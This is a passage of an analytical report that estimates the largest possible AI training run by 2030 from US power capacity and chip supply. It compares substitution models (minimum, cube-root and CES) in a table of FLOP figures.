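Recent construction makes 30 GW look low. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at once. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which suggests that American sites would need over 20 GW for chips already sold. Patel estimates that the country is adding roughly 20 GW in 2026, and five years at that pace would add 100 GW.

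If one training run can still use 26 percent of the total, a total of 100 GW raises the power ceiling from 2e29 to 6.7e29 FLOP. The table shows the largest run recalculated with the chip ceiling unchanged at 9e29 FLOP.

| Method | 30 GW for US AI | 100 GW for US AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (σ = 0) | 2.0e29 | 6.7e29 |
| Cube-root model, 60% of power fixed | 2.0e29 | 6.7e29 |
| Cube-root model, 40% of power fixed | 2.3e29 | 7.5e29 |
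| CES, σ = 0.5, cost weights | 4.5e29 | 8.2e29 |
| CES, σ = 1, cost weights | 5.9e29 | 8.3e29 |

Raising the power figure from 30 GW to the newer 100 GW multiplies the minimum by 3.3. Replacing the minimum with the cube-root model adds at most 16 percent. Setting σ to 1 with cost weights would add almost as much as the new power does, but only at 30 GW. At 100 GW, the power and chip ceilings are so close that raising σ from 0 to 1 adds less than 25 percent.

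A larger supply of chips matters much only if σ is high. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats power and chips separately. It projects that the US build-out will support runs of about 10 GW and that chip production could allow 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2030, or about 2e30 FLOP. Using that chip ceiling with the original power ceiling raises training compute at σ = 0.5 from 4.5e29 to 5.6e29 FLOP. Training compute doesn't change in the cube-root model, because the developer already has more chips than it can usefully switch on.

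If US AI had more than about 135 GW of power, chips would limit the largest training run instead. Patel expects the supply of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML to be the main constraint by 2030, and American power not to be a problem. The CES formula would then err in the other direction, by treating extra power as a substitute for chips. At σ = 1 and 200 GW it gives 1e30 FLOP, but the largest run would be 9e29 FLOP whatever σ was, because a chip cannot use more power than its rating allows.

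The share of national capacity that one company can put into a single run scales both ceilings equally, so the result is proportional to that share at every σ. If the leading company has 15 percent of the industry's capacity and uses four-fifths of it for training, one run gets 12 percent instead of 26, and the 100 GW figure at σ = 0 falls from 6.7e29 to about 3e29 FLOP. In practice, companies have used much less. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated in 2025 that a frontier training run used about 2.5 percent of installed AI computing capacity while it lasted. At that share, a training run in 2030 would use about 6e28 FLOP, even with 100 GW of power in the country.
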